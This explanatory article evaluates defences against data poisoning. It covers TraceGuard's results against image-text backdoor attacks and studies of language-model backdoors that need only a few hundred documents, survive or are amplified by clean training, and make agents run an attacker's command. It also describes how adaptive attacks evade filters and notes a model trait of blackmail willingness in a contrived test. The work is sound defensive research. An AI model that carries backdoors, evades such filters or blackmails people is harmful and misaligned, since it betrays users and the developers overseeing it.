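The comparison in *TraceGuard* covers 19 attacks. Eight target the training of image-text models or retrieval systems, and nine target the fine-tuning of models that write text about images. The other two came from work on image encoders, and for these the researchers added captions to the images. They used poison labels only to evaluate the results. The table gives average recall for each group, followed by the averages over all 19 attacks.

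| Filter | Recall, image-text training (8) | Recall, fine-tuning (9) | Recall, image encoders (2) | Recall, all 19 | False positive rate, all 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 65.6% | 16.1% | 12.3% | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | 75.1% | 22.7% | 43.0% | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Density detector | 4.1% | 11.0% | 4.5% | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| TraceGuard | 98.7% | 97.9% | 100% | 98.4% | 5.4% |

CLIPScore's average detection rate is misleading because hardly any result is close to it. It caught more than 93% of the poisons in six attacks and less than 27% in each of the other 13. It is a fast and good filter when captions don't fit their images, but close to useless otherwise. VDC caught more poisons on average but deleted nearly a quarter of the clean data.

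The density detector's figure is only about twice what random deletion would achieve. Against a backdoor triggered by a small patch, it removed 4.8% of the poisons and 4.95% of the clean examples, which is no better than chance. In the paper that introduced the detector, however, deleting 1% of the data stopped a patch backdoor.

The encoder may explain the difference. According to the instructions reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the detector needs a "CLIP encoder trained on these images". As with activation-based scores, that training can make the poisons stand out, while a ready-made encoder may not respond to the patch. In TraceGuard's setting, the defender filters the corpus before training anything on it, and the comparison doesn't specify which encoder the density detector used. If it was a ready-made one, the 7.4% is weak evidence of how well the detector works when used as intended. It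 would still show that the defender has to train on the unfiltered corpus before the method can work.

Because TraceGuard had high recall, it usually stopped the attack as well. After training on the filtered data, the attack measure was at most 1% in 13 cases and at most 10% in 17. Two of the attacks succeeded only 0.02% and 4.4% of the time to begin with, so those cases are not evidence of protection. A better test compared TraceGuard with random deletion of the same number of examples. The BadCLIP++ attack succeeded 89% of the time after random deletion and 4% after TraceGuard.

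Most of the deleted data is still clean. The figures for BadCLIP++ imply a poison rate of about 0.3%, and TraceGuard deleted 5% of that corpus, so roughly 94% of the deleted pairs were harmless. The model's performance on its normal task also fell by 14 to 19 percentage points in two of the fine-tuning attacks. Performance fell at least as far when the researchers deleted only the detected poisons, so false positives weren't the main reason. The model had apparently also been learning something useful from those poisons.

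### Where TraceGuard fails

ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that works through captions, succeeded 93.1% of the time before filtering and 94.0% afterwards, even though TraceGuard removed 91% of its poisons. In a separate run, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time when the researchers deleted only the poisons that TraceGuard had found, compared with 1.6% when they deleted all of them. The 9% that TraceGuard missed were therefore enough to sustain the attack.

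The results also vary with the poison rate in ways a defender couldn't predict. When the researchers resampled the BadCLIP++ data at different poison rates, TraceGuard deleted 10% of the data at each of four rates below 5% and found none of the poisons. At a poison rate of 20%, it found all of them. But in the main comparison it had found every BadCLIP++ poison at a rate of about 0.3%, so the rate alone can't explain the results. If the resampled corpora were much smaller, they may have contained too few poisons to form a recognisable group.

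Against another attack, TraceGuard detected every poisoned example when the poisoning rate was 10%, but only 3% of them when it was 20%. At the higher rate, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

*TraceGuard* reports that its method removed 5% to 10% of the data from unpoisoned corpora with a single source and 20% from an unpoisoned mixture. The mixture contained equal numbers of examples from each source, but the method deleted 41% of those from CC3M and 6% of those from one part of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Using it on a clean corpus would therefore noticeably change the training data. This is hard to avoid because, when no cut shows enough contrast, the method removes the smallest candidate share instead of deleting nothing.

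Attackers who know about TraceGuard can sometimes get around it. The researchers changed the images, the wording or both in three attacks. In two of them, the changes either failed to fool the filter or left the attack too weak to matter, which fits the idea that hiding the pattern weakens the attack. The third attack lost no strength on average, while the filter's recall fell from 100% to 13%. After filtering, that attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with under 2% before the change. These results varied a lot between training runs, but they show that hiding the pattern doesn't always weaken an attack much.

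The choice of encoder can matter just as much. TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poisons with one version of CLIP but only 1% with another. For a different attack, the same switch raised recall from zero to nearly 100%. Combining several encoders might help, but it would mean more deletions.

TraceGuard can also miss an attack when several are present at once. In two mixtures of four attacks, it caught at least 90% of the poisons from three and almost none from the fourth. It selects a single suspicious group, which may not include every attack.

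The computation is practical for moderate datasets. On six H100 GPUs, processing about 100,000 examples took between half an hour and an hour, and the largest corpus, with 592,000 examples, took three to four hours. The time for encoding and first scoring grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so those steps alone would take 37 to 50 days on the same hardware for the 400 million pairs in LAION-400M. A large developer could spread the work over more GPUs, and it would still take far less compute than training.

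### How few documents a language model needs

Language models train on even larger corpora, and an attacker may need only a tiny share of the text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

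Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, so the number of poisoned documents would grow with model size, because larger models are trained on more text. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every model size they tested, while 100 were not. Models with the same number of poisoned documents also learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training, even when one had seen 20 times as much clean text as another.

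The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

or one token in about 620,000. For the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. If 250 documents were also enough in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the share would be one in 36 million. Souly and colleagues didn't test models that large, and their attack had a simple aim, so other backdoors may need more.

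Such low poisoning rates make filtering very difficult. If ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus contains about 260 million documents. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would delete about 2.6 million clean documents and catch at most 250 poisoned ones.

However, the filter might not need to catch every poisoned document. Since an attack with 100 documents failed, removing 150 of the 250 could be enough, a recall of 60%. But an attacker can easily write more documents. If they planted 2,500, the filter would have to remove 96% of them to leave only 100.

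### Poisons that survive later training

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on data they can choose more carefully. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors, but slowly.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted during pretraining largely survived later training on clean data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer, in three stages: learning from example conversations, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

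The agent was supposed to run the attacker's command whenever a user's request contained a certain kind of file path. The largest model did so for 92.0% of test requests after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. The smaller models reached 51.9% and 13.1%. On ordinary requests, the models produced the command 0.0% of the time, and their general abilities matched those of an unpoisoned model, so routine tests would not have revealed the problem.

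凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, points out that this measure is generous. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each request and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. The average success rate per attempt could be as low as 8%, because 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. Even that rate would be dangerous in an agent that many people use every day.

The poison rate was also much higher than in the study by Souly and colleagues, with 100 million poisoned tokens compared with 420,000. Hu and colleagues report that the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

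Clean training can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models to teach them to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded only 0% to 0.2% of the time. Clean reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, because the tool gave correct answers and consulting it earned more reward than working without it. A defender who filtered the data and measured attack success right after fine-tuning would have concluded that the model was safe.

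### Scoring documents for a language model

Few studies seem to have tested outlier scores directly on language-model data, so much of what follows about specific scores is inferred from how the attacks work.

Perplexity, one obvious score, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A model that guessed evenly among 200,000 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 200,000. The random tokens that Souly and colleagues used would come close to that, so a perplexity filter would probably catch their documents easily. It would also delete unusual but genuine text, such as data tables or writing in rare languages.

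The same filter would probably miss the poisons of Hu and colleagues, because a language model wrote them in fluent prose. Many resemble routine documents, such as software change notes or forum answers, and state that the trigger calls for the command. In most of the tests, these documents worked better than imitation conversations, which a filter could recognise by their format.

Distances between feature vectors don't look promising here either. The researchers generated the documents from 10,000 topics and 50 writing styles, so an encoder that represents subject matter would place them among genuine documents on the same topics, neither isolated nor tightly grouped. Yu and colleagues' test, described earlier, gives another reason for doubt, because comparing feature vectors found practically none of the documents that had taught a model a fact.

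However, the documents all pair the same kind of trigger with a command that leads to one web address. A search for rare strings that recur across unrelated topics might find this pattern, and TraceGuard does roughly that with captions. Many web addresses recur for innocent reasons, so the search would need a way to rank them.

Activation scores have worked on text when the task had labels. Chen and colleagues separated poisoned film reviews from clean ones without error, but they could train a small classifier on the reviews and look at each label separately. With pretraining text, a defender would need some substitute for the labels and a model that had already learned the backdoor.

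Having another language model read the data can also be unreliable. In Zhang's experiments, these auditors reached a precision of only 4.5% even after repeated improvements to their instructions, so about 21 of every 22 cases they flagged were false alarms.

Research on unwanted traits suggests that the harmful signal may lie entirely in documents that look harmless. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini picked up from a teacher, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For both traits, they found small sets of prompts where having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. Other data evidently carried the same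 trait. Nobody planted these traits, but an attacker who controlled a teacher could benefit from the same effect.

In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked with deliberately poisoned data of this kind. Their method, GradDiff, identifies the planted trait without needing a description of it in advance. A defender who knew the trait could then test the model for it, even if no single document stood out.

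The effect of a document can also depend on what else is in the corpus, as in the earlier experiments where clean examples made a backdoor reliable. In another test from that study, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. With that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to a model without the fine-tuning. When the cheating examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were clean examples with an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 16%. Screening each supplier's data separately can therefore miss a backdoor that appears only after the developer combines the datasets.
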